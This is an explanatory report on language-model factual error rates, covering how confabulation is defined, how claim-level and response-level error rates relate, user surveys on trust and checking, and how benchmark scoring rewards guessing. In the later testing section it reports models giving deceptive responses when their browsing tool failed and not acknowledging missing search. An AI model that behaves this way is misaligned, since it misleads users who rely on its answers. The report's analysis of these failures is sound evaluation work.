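# How Reliable Language-Model Research Answers Are, and How Reliable Users Think They Are

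## What counts as an error in a research answer

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write replies to whatever a person types. They run inside chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and, increasingly, inside search engines. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information, more than use them for any other purpose in the survey.

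Many users are pleased with what they get, and many have also been burned by it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a version of the model interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. Unreliability was nonetheless the most common worry, and 29% had seen it get in the way of good decisions. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into it themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of better decisions thanks to AI. (These were active users who had found enough value to stay, so the 81% leaves out people who gave up.)

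The two reports are compatible, because a tool can be wrong in one answer out of ten and still save its user an afternoon of work. But anyone measuring how often it is wrong has to decide what an error is and what to count.

### Where an answer comes from

A research answer is a model's reply to a request for facts, sources or a synthesis of evidence. It can be a single date or a report of many pages.

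In the simplest case, the model writes from memory, using patterns stored in its parameters during training. Training stops at a cut-off date, and nothing in the reply shows where a statement came from. For a search-grounded answer, the system first retrieves web pages or documents, and the model then writes with that text as part of its input, usually adding links. A deep research system searches and reads repeatedly before it produces a long report with citations.

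Retrieval fills gaps in a model's memory, but it can also introduce errors when the system fetches a bad page or the model misreports a good one. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that citations may raise perceived reliability more than actual reliability, since showing a citation is easier than verifying it.

### Kinds of error

The clearest error is an invented fact. In 2022 a magazine asked ChatGPT to write a news article on Tesla's latest quarter. The article was coherent, but its financial figures were made up.

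Inventing a source is a closely related error. A user tested ChatGPT with a false premise by asking about "Harold Coward's idea of dynamic canonicity". ChatGPT credited Coward, a scholar of religion, with a book on the subject, and kept affirming that the book was real when the user questioned it. An invented book is at least easy to catch, because a user can check a library catalogue.

A real source that does not contain the claim takes longer to catch. Suppose an answer states that a drug prevents strokes and links to a trial that measured only blood pressure. The link opens and the journal is respectable, so only someone who reads the paper will find the mismatch. The statement is an unsupported claim even if another trial has shown it to be true.

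An outdated fact is an error that was once correct, such as last year's minimum wage given as today's. A missing caveat is even subtler, because each sentence in the answer may be defensible. For example, a tenant may read that the law allows withholding rent until the landlord makes repairs, in an answer that omits that this holds only in some places and only after written notice. A tenant who acts on that answer could lose the flat.

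"Error" covers confabulated, outdated, misattributed and misleadingly incomplete statements. Some are harder to count than others. A checker who takes statements one at a time will catch the Tesla figures but may well pass the advice on rent, because no single statement in it is false. Published error rates therefore probably undercount omissions.

### Confabulation and hallucination

Researchers usually call invented facts and sources "hallucinations", but they do not agree on what the word means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Other work also applies the term to departures from a source text, errors of logic, and answers in which the model expressed uncertainty. Of 24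 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

"Hallucination" is also a psychiatric term for perceiving something that is not there, and critics object that using it for a text generator implies that the generator has perceptions. "Confabulation" is a clinical term too, but it describes model errors more closely because it refers to false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. In the broad sense, a model's confabulation is false or invented content that it states as fact, and many studies use "hallucination" to mean the same thing.

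Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly. They ask a model the same question in several wordings and settings. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original mistake a semantic illusion, after the people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation, which probably means the model lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. About ten paraphrases are enough for stable labels. Developers can use the distinction to choose between changing the prompt and supplying new information. A reader with only one answer sees the same confident falsehood either way, so the broad sense is more practical for judging answers, and "confabulation" has that meaning from here on.

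*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality, which is correctness about the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the input. The distinction matters once a system retrieves documents, because a test of one property can miss failures of the other. A model can faithfully summarise a mistaken web page and pass on a falsehood, or it can add a true statement that none of its sources contain.

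A model may also abstain by giving no answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts replies to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and o4-mini 1%. An accuracy score alone does not show how often a model abstains, and scoreboards that rank models by accuracy favour guessing.

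### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A claim is one factual statement that someone could check. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims: the city, the year and the prizes. The claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are wrong. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of GPT-5.2's claims that contain a factual error and the share of its responses that contain at least one major factual error. The technology site AIgazine reads the charts as showing that GPT-5.2 Thinking made factual errors in 0.8% of claims and major factual errors in 5.8% of responses. The model can therefore seem more or less reliable depending on which figure is quoted, even if the quotation is correct.

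A short formula connects the two rates. Let p be the chance that a single claim is wrong. The chance that it is right is 1 − p. If errors strike independently, the chance that all n claims in an answer are right is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Take a claim-level rate of 2% and a report of 40 claims. Then 0.98 to the 40th power is about 0.45, which leaves a chance of about 55% that the report contains an error. Length does most of the damage, as other combinations show:

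| Claim-level error rate | 5 claims | 10 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

For a 40-claim report to have only a 5% chance of containing any error, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.13%, or roughly one wrong claim in 780.

Errors in an answer are not independent, although it is convenient to assume they are. A model that mixes up two companies with the same name will probably get the founding date, the revenue and the chief executive all wrong. Kim and colleagues describe errors that snowball as a model elaborates on a flawed premise to keep its text coherent. One researcher told Anthropic's interviewer about answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways".

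When errors cluster, the claim-level error rate only sets limits on the response-level rate. If 2% of claims are wrong, reports of 40 claims contain 0.8 errors each on average. If no report had more than one error, 80% of reports would contain one. If errors always came in fours, 20% would contain errors, and if every claim in a flawed report were wrong, only 2% would. Clustering therefore leaves more reports free of errors, but a reader who finds one error has reason to expect others in the same report.

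Figures for two models, published with OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), allow a rough check of the formula. In a chart of ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI reports that 12.7% of claims by its older model o3 were wrong and that its responses averaged 7.7 correct claims. At about 8.8 total claims per response, the formula predicts an error in about 70% of responses, while the chart shows a major error in 22.0%. For gpt-5-thinking, with 4.5% of claims wrong and 7.2 correct claims per response, the formula predicts an error in about 29% of responses, while the chart shows a major error in 4.8%.

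Clustering is only part of the explanation, because the response-level figure excludes minor errors and the claim-level figure includes them. For gpt-5-thinking, this exclusion probably matters more than clustering. Its claim-level error rate implies about one wrong claim for every three responses. If all of those wrong claims fell within the 4.8% of responses counted as flawed, each flawed response would have about seven, which is close to the total number of claims in an average answer. The formula is a fair guide to how risk grows with length, but it doesn't reliably predict any particular published figure.

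### Four choices behind a published rate

Any published error rate depends on the questions asked, the system tested and its settings, who graded the answers, and what they counted as an error. Changing any of these can affect the rate more than switching to a new model does.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results on hard prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The company warns that the resulting error rates do not describe ordinary use. They work well for comparing models on the same prompts, where GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Comparing them with the GPT-5.2 rates would not measure progress, because the prompts were different.

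People also make the opposite mistake of applying a test's error rate to everyday use. The New York Times asked the startup Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and about one in ten contained false information. TechSpot relays an estimate based on that rate that, at 5 trillion searches a year, users could see more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. This estimate assumes that every search produces an overview and that overviews are wrong as often for ordinary searches as for the test questions.

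Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were free of errors with search and 88.0% without it, so turning search off roughly doubled the share of answers with errors. The model ran at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that allows the most computation before answering, but OpenAI's August 2026 card says that the lowest reasoning settings account for the vast majority of usage.

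OpenAI used another language model as the grader in all these tests and acknowledges that such graders may make errors. Grader errors matter most when the true error rate is low. If 1% of claims are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of the correct ones, the measured error rate will be about 1.8%, and more than half of the flagged claims will be correct. Using human experts as graders also has drawbacks, including cost, bias and gaps in their knowledge.

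Testers also define errors differently. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI counts a response as flawed if it contains any factual error; in the GPT-5.2 card, it counted only those with a major error. Other testers have to decide whether to count an abstention, or a true statement whose citation does not support it, as an error. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its error rate is 15% of the questions, 25% of the answers it gave, or 55% if the tester counts every abstention as a failure. All three are defensible, and readers can rarely tell from a headline which one was used.

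### Useful, trusted and accurate

An answer is accurate if it agrees with the facts, which has to be checked. It is useful if it helps the person who asked, and trusted if that person is prepared to rely on it. A reading list with two invented titles is inaccurate, but it can still be useful to a scholar without her trusting it, if she looks up every entry and finds three papers that are new to her.

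Surveys often use one of these as a proxy for another. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025, measured usefulness and trust separately. Among people who had seen such summaries, 20% found them extremely or very useful and another 52% found them somewhat useful. Only 53% had at least some trust in the information, including 6% who trusted it a lot. Therefore, at least 19% found the summaries at least somewhat useful without having at least some trust in them.

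Survey answers also depend on wording. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports a YouGov survey presented in July 2026. Like Pew's 53%, the 28% measures trust, not accuracy. The gap between the two figures doesn't show that trust collapsed within a year, because Pew asked about "at least some" trust in one kind of summary, while YouGov surveyed people about AI search and assistants.

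Müller and colleagues use a separate term, perceived reliability, for the user's judgement. They had 193 people question chatbots and rate the output, with scores from −1 to +1. Factual accuracy scored 0.34, the verifiability of sources 0.18 and the absence of deceptive presentation 0.09, so wrong facts bothered these users less than facts they couldn't trace. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and the researchers state explicitly that they did not estimate a hallucination rate.

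Other measures relate what users believe to how often a system is right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence, or a user's own confidence, matches how often the answers are right. The detection rate is the share of errors that a user notices. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. A survey question about trust cannot measure any of these, because each requires knowing which answers were wrong.

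## What users say about usefulness and mistakes

Surveys and interviews are the most direct record of whether people feel helped and which mistakes they believe they have caught.

### Benefits and errors in the same interviews

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to its automated interviewer. It published the results in March 2026. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. 81% said yes, but a single success at any time was enough to justify that answer.

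Claude sorted each respondent's answer into one category. The largest, at 32.0%, was faster or automated work, while only 7.2% described help with research, such as reviewing literature or making sense of complex material. One of these was a doctor in Israel who credited AI with finding two studies of a neurological disorder after local neurologists had failed to explain the doctor's symptoms. Another 18.9% said AI had not delivered, but that category includes both complaints about inaccurate answers and complaints about things AI does not yet do, such as emptying the dishwasher.

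Anthropic reports two figures for unreliability, 26.7% and 37%, which come from different classifiers applied to different parts of the interview. The 26.7% comes from replies to one question about how AI could develop in ways that go against the person's vision or values. Claude could attach several labels to each reply, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. Unreliability was a more common concern than jobs and the economy (22.3%).

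The 37% comes from another classifier, which checked the whole interview for any substantial discussion of unreliability getting in the way of good decisions. Someone who described a fake citation while talking about work, then named job losses when asked about the future, would count towards the 37% but not the 26.7%. The question about worries also asked about the future, so people who saw errors as a present nuisance had less reason to mention them. A headline figure can therefore differ by ten points depending on which part of a conversation the analysts count.

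The same analysis found that 22% of people raised better decisions as a benefit of AI. Anthropic compared five such pairs of benefits and harms, and this was the only one in which more people raised the harm. Both sides spoke mostly from experience: 79% of those who raised unreliability had met it firsthand, as had 88% of those who raised better decisions. By contrast, only 46% of the people who worried that AI would weaken their thinking had seen that happen. ("Firsthand" includes things people had observed around them but not things they had read in the news.)

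Many people reported both a benefit and the matching harm. Across the five pairs, the two appeared in the same interview at 1.6 to 3.0 times a baseline rate. Lawyers are the clearest example, with high rates of both. People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised the subject at nearly twice the average rate.

Models may do worse on legal questions, but lawyers are also unusually likely to find out about mistakes. Opponents and judges look up the cases that lawyers cite, and courts have recorded many invented ones. A hobbyist who asks about Roman roads usually has no one checking the answer. The interviews therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from more errors and how much from errors being discovered more often.

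Users also lose time to the errors they catch. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, while about 18% said the savings were partly illusory, in some cases because they had to check the answers. One American described a "permanent 'fact-check tax'" on answers that sound confident but are often wrong.

The sample left out people who had given up, and the study's design probably made the answers even more positive. The interviewer asked about hopes before worries, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may have dwelt on the positive and put less effort into later answers. The interviewer was also a version of Claude, which may have led some Claude users to soften their complaints. Claude then coded the replies, including complaints about language models. These limitations don't make the reports of errors less credible. If anything, 29% is a strikingly high share of such a well-disposed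 group to have seen unreliability damage decisions.

### What the general public reports

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. It found that 28% of US adults thought chatbots made them better informed, while 5% thought chatbots made them less informed. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its surveys also include people who stopped using chatbots or never used them.

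The 28% looks like a poor result until one notices that it is a share of all adults, and 51% of adults do not use chatbots. Pew put the question only to the 2,605 people who do. The survey's detailed results give the figures for that group:

| | All US adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots to search for information | 42% | 86% |
| Say chatbots help how informed they are | 28% | 58% |
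| Say chatbots neither help nor hurt | 16% | 32% |
| Say chatbots hurt how informed they are | 5% | 10% |

Among users, people who feel better informed outnumber those who feel worse informed by nearly six to one. More users said chatbots helped a little (41%) than a lot (17%). The overall response rate was only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting corrects for age, education and similar traits, but may not correct for an interest in technology.

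Figures that leave out non-users understate distrust. Among adults who do not use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and another 30% gave it as a minor one. About 23% of all adults avoid chatbots at least partly because they strongly doubt the information, not far below the 28% who feel better informed. Some of the doubters may have seen errors themselves, while others may only have heard about them.

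People also have trouble judging how informed they are, because a clear, confident explanation usually makes them feel better informed even when it is false. The 58% therefore includes both people who learned something true and people who learned something false without noticing. A survey could separate the two groups only by testing what they know.

### News, and not knowing what is true

Pew Research Center asked more directly about errors in its August 2025 survey, which also covered AI search summaries. *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% rarely. Pew asked this quarter of adults the questions about quality.

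In a Pew survey, about half of the people who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, including 16% who saw it often or extremely often. Another 22% said they rarely or never did, and 29% were not sure. A third found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy, and 42% didn't know.

Roughly 49% of these news users reported seeing inaccurate news at least sometimes, but only 24% found it easy to tell true from false. So at least about a quarter reported seeing inaccurate news without finding it easy to tell, even if everyone who did find it easy also reported inaccuracies. They may have noticed a few obvious mistakes and been unsure about the rest. Some may also have taken accurate news for false, since Pew asked about news that people "think" is inaccurate and nobody checked the stories.

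Among people under 30, 59% said they saw inaccuracies at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. There were no major differences by party or education. Younger adults use chatbots more, so they may come across more errors. They may also be better at spotting errors or quicker to suspect them. Any of these explanations would fit the figures, so the lower figure for older users doesn't establish that they receive more accurate answers.

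A Pew Research Center newsletter presented these results alongside an audit by European public broadcasters, which found a significant problem in 45% of AI answers about news. The two figures are similar, but Pew counted people who reported seeing errors, while the audit counted answers with problems. Half of all users could truthfully say they sometimes saw errors even if only one news answer in a hundred were wrong.

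### Scientists and the cost of checking

Scientists should be better placed than most people to judge research answers, and they have good reason to check them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists as part of a project by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week on average, most of which went back into research.

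According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), that average covers only researchers who reported a net saving, so it leaves out anyone who broke even or lost time. The 637 participants, who worked in the US and the UK, came from online panels, and frequent AI users may have been more likely to take part, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

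The survey's findings about checking are more useful. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

The amount of checking is a poor guide to the number of errors because some outputs take longer to check than others. Scientists can test a mathematical proof against formal rules, but they need a laboratory experiment to test a predicted protein function. More accurate models may not save much of this time. If one output in fifty is wrong instead of one in ten, a scientist who cannot tell in advance which one still has to check all fifty.

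An OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), supplements scientists' self-reports with records of what they did. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about one request in three. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

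The follow-up rate doesn't measure how often answers were wrong or how often scientists checked them. Asking the model to explain a step counts as a follow-up even if the step was right, and the messages don't show when a scientist closes the chat and opens the original paper. The remaining two-thirds of requests could include answers that were correct, answers that scientists checked elsewhere, and answers that they accepted without checking.

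The OpenAI team also questioned 251 of the scientists. About 45% said that having to check or correct answers limited the tool's value, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许悦, 2026), which relays a report in *Nature*. Yet 98% expected AI to speed up discovery, so at least 43% must have held both views. The scientists also estimated that they were completing research tasks almost twice as fast.

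许悦 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the speed estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse. The participants had signed up for a free research plan, so many of them were probably enthusiasts. The 45% figure is therefore more persuasive than the speed estimates, because people who like a tool have little reason to exaggerate the trouble it causes them.

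### How often people say they check

Reported checking rates vary widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown. It reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 38% said they always verified the information they received, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

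Ryser and colleagues contrast this with two larger surveys. A global study by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. An index by EY, another consultancy, found that fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content. In Germany, 27% did.

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because people who check selectively also leave some answers unchecked. Adding the 51% who checked selectively to the 11% who never checked gives 62% who left at least some answers unchecked. That is close to the 66% in the KPMG study, if that figure counts anyone who sometimes skips the check. The 38% who always checked is also not far above EY's "fewer than a third". Plausibly, about a third of users claim to check habitually and most of the rest check occasionally.

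Even the 38% is probably too high. Some participants who said they always verified also admitted to relying on AI summaries without question. Answering "always" makes a respondent look careful, and the survey did not observe anyone checking. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter of the participants were students, who have a particular reason to check what they hand in. The researchers suggest comparing such answers with chat logs.

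Users also mean different things by "checking." One participant meant a second search on Google, and another meant consulting several sources. A user can confirm that a cited paper exists without checking whether it supports the claim.

### How people decide which answers to doubt

Since most people check selectively, the errors they find depend on which answers they choose to check. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, a quarter of the participants said they decided based on the likely consequences of a mistake. They would verify a fact for a university essay but not one they looked up out of curiosity. One participant reported checking when a mistake would have serious consequences, when the topic was beyond their own knowledge, or when the answer seemed illogical.

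Users are sensible to check answers according to how serious a mistake would be. The third trigger is weaker, because a confabulation usually looks like a correct answer. Another participant verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", a habit that misses fluently written errors.

In the survey, about 68% of users said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Of those who had, 58% recognised them by poor content quality, such as inconsistent or wrong answers. Users can notice these errors from the answer itself, but they cannot report errors they miss. One of the unsure participants had not noticed any hallucinations but could not "rule out being affected".

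In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) report similar accounts from 25 interviews held between February and September 2024. The study mainly examined how ChatGPT portrays gender, but the researchers also asked participants to recall incorrect answers and explain how they had recognised them. Most said they could generally spot errors, especially on subjects they knew. One noticed errors on topics they were "already researching". On unfamiliar subjects, some used a search engine and others relied on intuition. One said they could sometimes tell because an answer had "a weird way to say it".

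Users' main defence against errors is therefore their own knowledge, but they most need research answers on subjects they know little about. Someone who already knows the history of a law can spot a wrong date in it, but has little reason to ask. People who say they can "generally tell" when an answer is wrong are judging only from the errors they noticed. Experiments with planted or known errors can test how well their ways of catching errors work.

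What people say about relying on chatbots in serious matters is also an unreliable guide to what they do. In the interviews by Gaba and colleagues, 17 of 25 participants were reluctant to trust ChatGPT with a medical diagnosis, even to assist a doctor. In Pew's 2026 survey, 42% of chatbot users said they used chatbots to get medical advice. These were different people answering different questions, and the tools had improved in between, so the two findings do not prove that people act against their stated views.

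Finding errors does not always reduce users' trust. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a slight fall and 31% a significant one. Those whose trust was unchanged may have already expected errors, or may have considered them unimportant. The questionnaire itself also affected trust, because it included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." This participant had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and apparently had not known about the problem.

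### From noticed errors to an error rate

Pew asked how often people saw inaccurate news, in words such as "sometimes", and Ryser and colleagues asked whether people had observed hallucinations. Neither asked users what share of answers they thought were wrong, which would have allowed a direct comparison with measured error rates.

Two of the German-speaking participants nonetheless expressed their trust as a percentage. One said 90–95%. The other trusted the information 100% "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when it had to be correct.

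Although those numbers look like estimates of accuracy, the participant was describing willingness to rely on an answer, which ought to fall as the stakes rise. The second set cannot be an estimate of accuracy, because a model does not become less accurate when the user has more to lose. The 90–95% may also describe willingness to rely on an answer, so reading it as a belief that 5–10% of answers are wrong could be a mistake.

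Nor can researchers recover an error rate from the share of people who have ever met an error. Let e be the chance that an answer contains an error, d the chance that the user notices it, and n the number of answers the user has read. If answers are independent and nobody mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one, the chance that the user has noticed at least one error is

1 − (1 − ed)^n.

Suppose a user has a 1% chance of noticing an error in any one answer (ed = 1%). The chance that they have noticed at least one error is 18% after 20 answers, 63% after 100, and over 99% after 500. The model's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so whether someone reports having "ever" met a hallucination depends partly on how much they use the tool.

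The formula also contains e and d only as a product, so the survey result can't separate them. If the typical user had read 100 answers, a result of 68% would imply that ed was about 1.1%. That could mean that 1.1% of answers were wrong and users caught every error, or that 11% were wrong and users caught one in ten, which would be much worse for anyone relying on the answers.

Because users notice only some errors, trends in reported errors are hard to interpret too. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong answers from 10% to 5%, but its remaining errors are subtler, so users notice 5% of them instead of 20%. The share of answers in which users notice an error falls from 2% to 0.25%, so complaints drop by seven-eighths while actual errors drop by half. Persuading people to check more would raise the number of reported errors without making any model worse.

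Users' reports are good evidence that errors occur, and they show which errors annoy people, create extra work or reduce trust. They are also the natural way to find out whether people are satisfied. But they leave out errors that nobody noticed, which are usually discovered only by luck.

Illingworth (2026) describes such a case in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had written. The summary included a claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, written in workshops with two community groups, and had nothing to do with memory. The summary also got the year wrong. It was well written, and the precise percentage made it sound checked. Most readers would have had no reason to doubt it and could honestly have called it useful and reported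 no mistakes in a survey.

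## Error rates on test questions and real conversations

Testers can catch errors that users miss by asking questions whose answers they already know, or by checking each claim in a reply against the web. For leading models released within a year of each other, such tests have produced error rates from under 1% to over 90%. Most of that spread comes from how hard the questions were and what the testers divided the number of errors by.

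### Why models guess

A language model learns by predicting text. It picks up facts that many documents repeat and rules that apply widely, such as how to add two numbers. A private person's birthday is harder to learn, because it doesn't follow from any rule and may appear in only one document or none.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well should produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, even under ideal conditions, and that this rate should differ between types of fact.

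The Good–Turing estimate uses the items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Suppose 20 of every 100 birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. The estimate then implies that about 20% of new mentions would concern birthdays the text never gave. A model that writes about birthdays as freely as people do would have to make up roughly that share. Famous people's birthdays appear many times, so they add almost nothing to that share.

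In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai, Vempala and two other researchers extended the argument by relating writing true statements to the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. A model that cannot tell the right birthday from the wrong ones cannot reliably write the right one either, so confabulation can arise from this ordinary kind of error.

A model can still respond "I don't know." The researchers blame grading for how often models guess instead. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a score.

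On a hypothetical 100-question test, a model can reliably answer 60 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 40.

| On the 40 unknown questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy score | Score with a point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Always abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Guessing raises the accuracy score by 10 points and adds 30 false answers. Developers who compare the two versions on accuracy alone will keep the one that guesses.

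Penalizing wrong answers changes when a model should guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above k/(1 + k). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is more than 90% likely.

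Real models show the same pattern on OpenAI's SimpleQA test, which has just over 4,000 questions. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong without web access. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained about half the time, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

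The OpenAI researchers want the makers of popular tests to change their scoring and doubt that adding more hallucination tests would be enough. A developer's model could do well on one test that rewards caution and still score higher on all the others by guessing.

### Missing information and misused knowledge

If models have learned to guess, they should also answer questions that leave out essential information. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked each model 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with the subject removed. For example, a question about the tribe that Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

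The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. The error rate on those answers was 52.0%, up from 39.1% on the complete questions. The models stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only about 6% of those answers.

Answers containing a hedge such as "I think" or "might" were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a hedge was a good reason to check. But answers without one were still wrong 40.2% of the time, and they made up 75.3% of all wrong answers.

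The error rate here also depends on the denominator. When the researchers removed the subject, wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because requests for clarification replaced some right and wrong answers. Right answers fell much further, from 59.9% to 31.8%.

These results fit OpenAI's explanation but do not establish it, because the researchers varied the questions and not the training. They also ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and 14 of the questions referred to answer options that the models were not given.

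OpenAI's training of GPT-5 provides more direct evidence. The company gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. It then tested the model on research tasks with a disabled or faulty browsing tool. OpenAI classed 11% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% for the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

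OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search but has no working search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Users who ask for current information need to know when the search tool isn't working, because an answer from memory can look the same as one from a search.

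Models make some errors even when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description that fitted both, except for one fact that ruled one out. In their example, the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may pick Einstein because its training text links him so strongly with relativity.

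Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates between 2.5% and 37.2% on 2,925 such questions. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke this mistake, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In many of the errors, the model failed to use the deciding facts even though it could answer separate questions about them correctly. This failure resembles the "semantic illusions" that Kim and colleagues found.

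### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that penalises wrong guesses. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), is meant to measure what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

The original version of the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, and a model that is right and wrong equally often scores zero. At the launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8.

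The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer. The remainder are abstentions and partial answers. A rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of answers are wrong. If A is the share of questions answered correctly and H is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly is

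H × (1 − A).

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the remaining 32.8% (its hallucination rate), or about 24% of all questions. Since it attempted 93.4% of the questions, roughly one in four of its attempts was wrong.

Its predecessor, Fable 5, answered 65.4% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which means it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. The newer model's shares of right and wrong answers were each about two points higher, so the overall scores were level, though a chart of accuracy alone would have shown only the gain in right answers.

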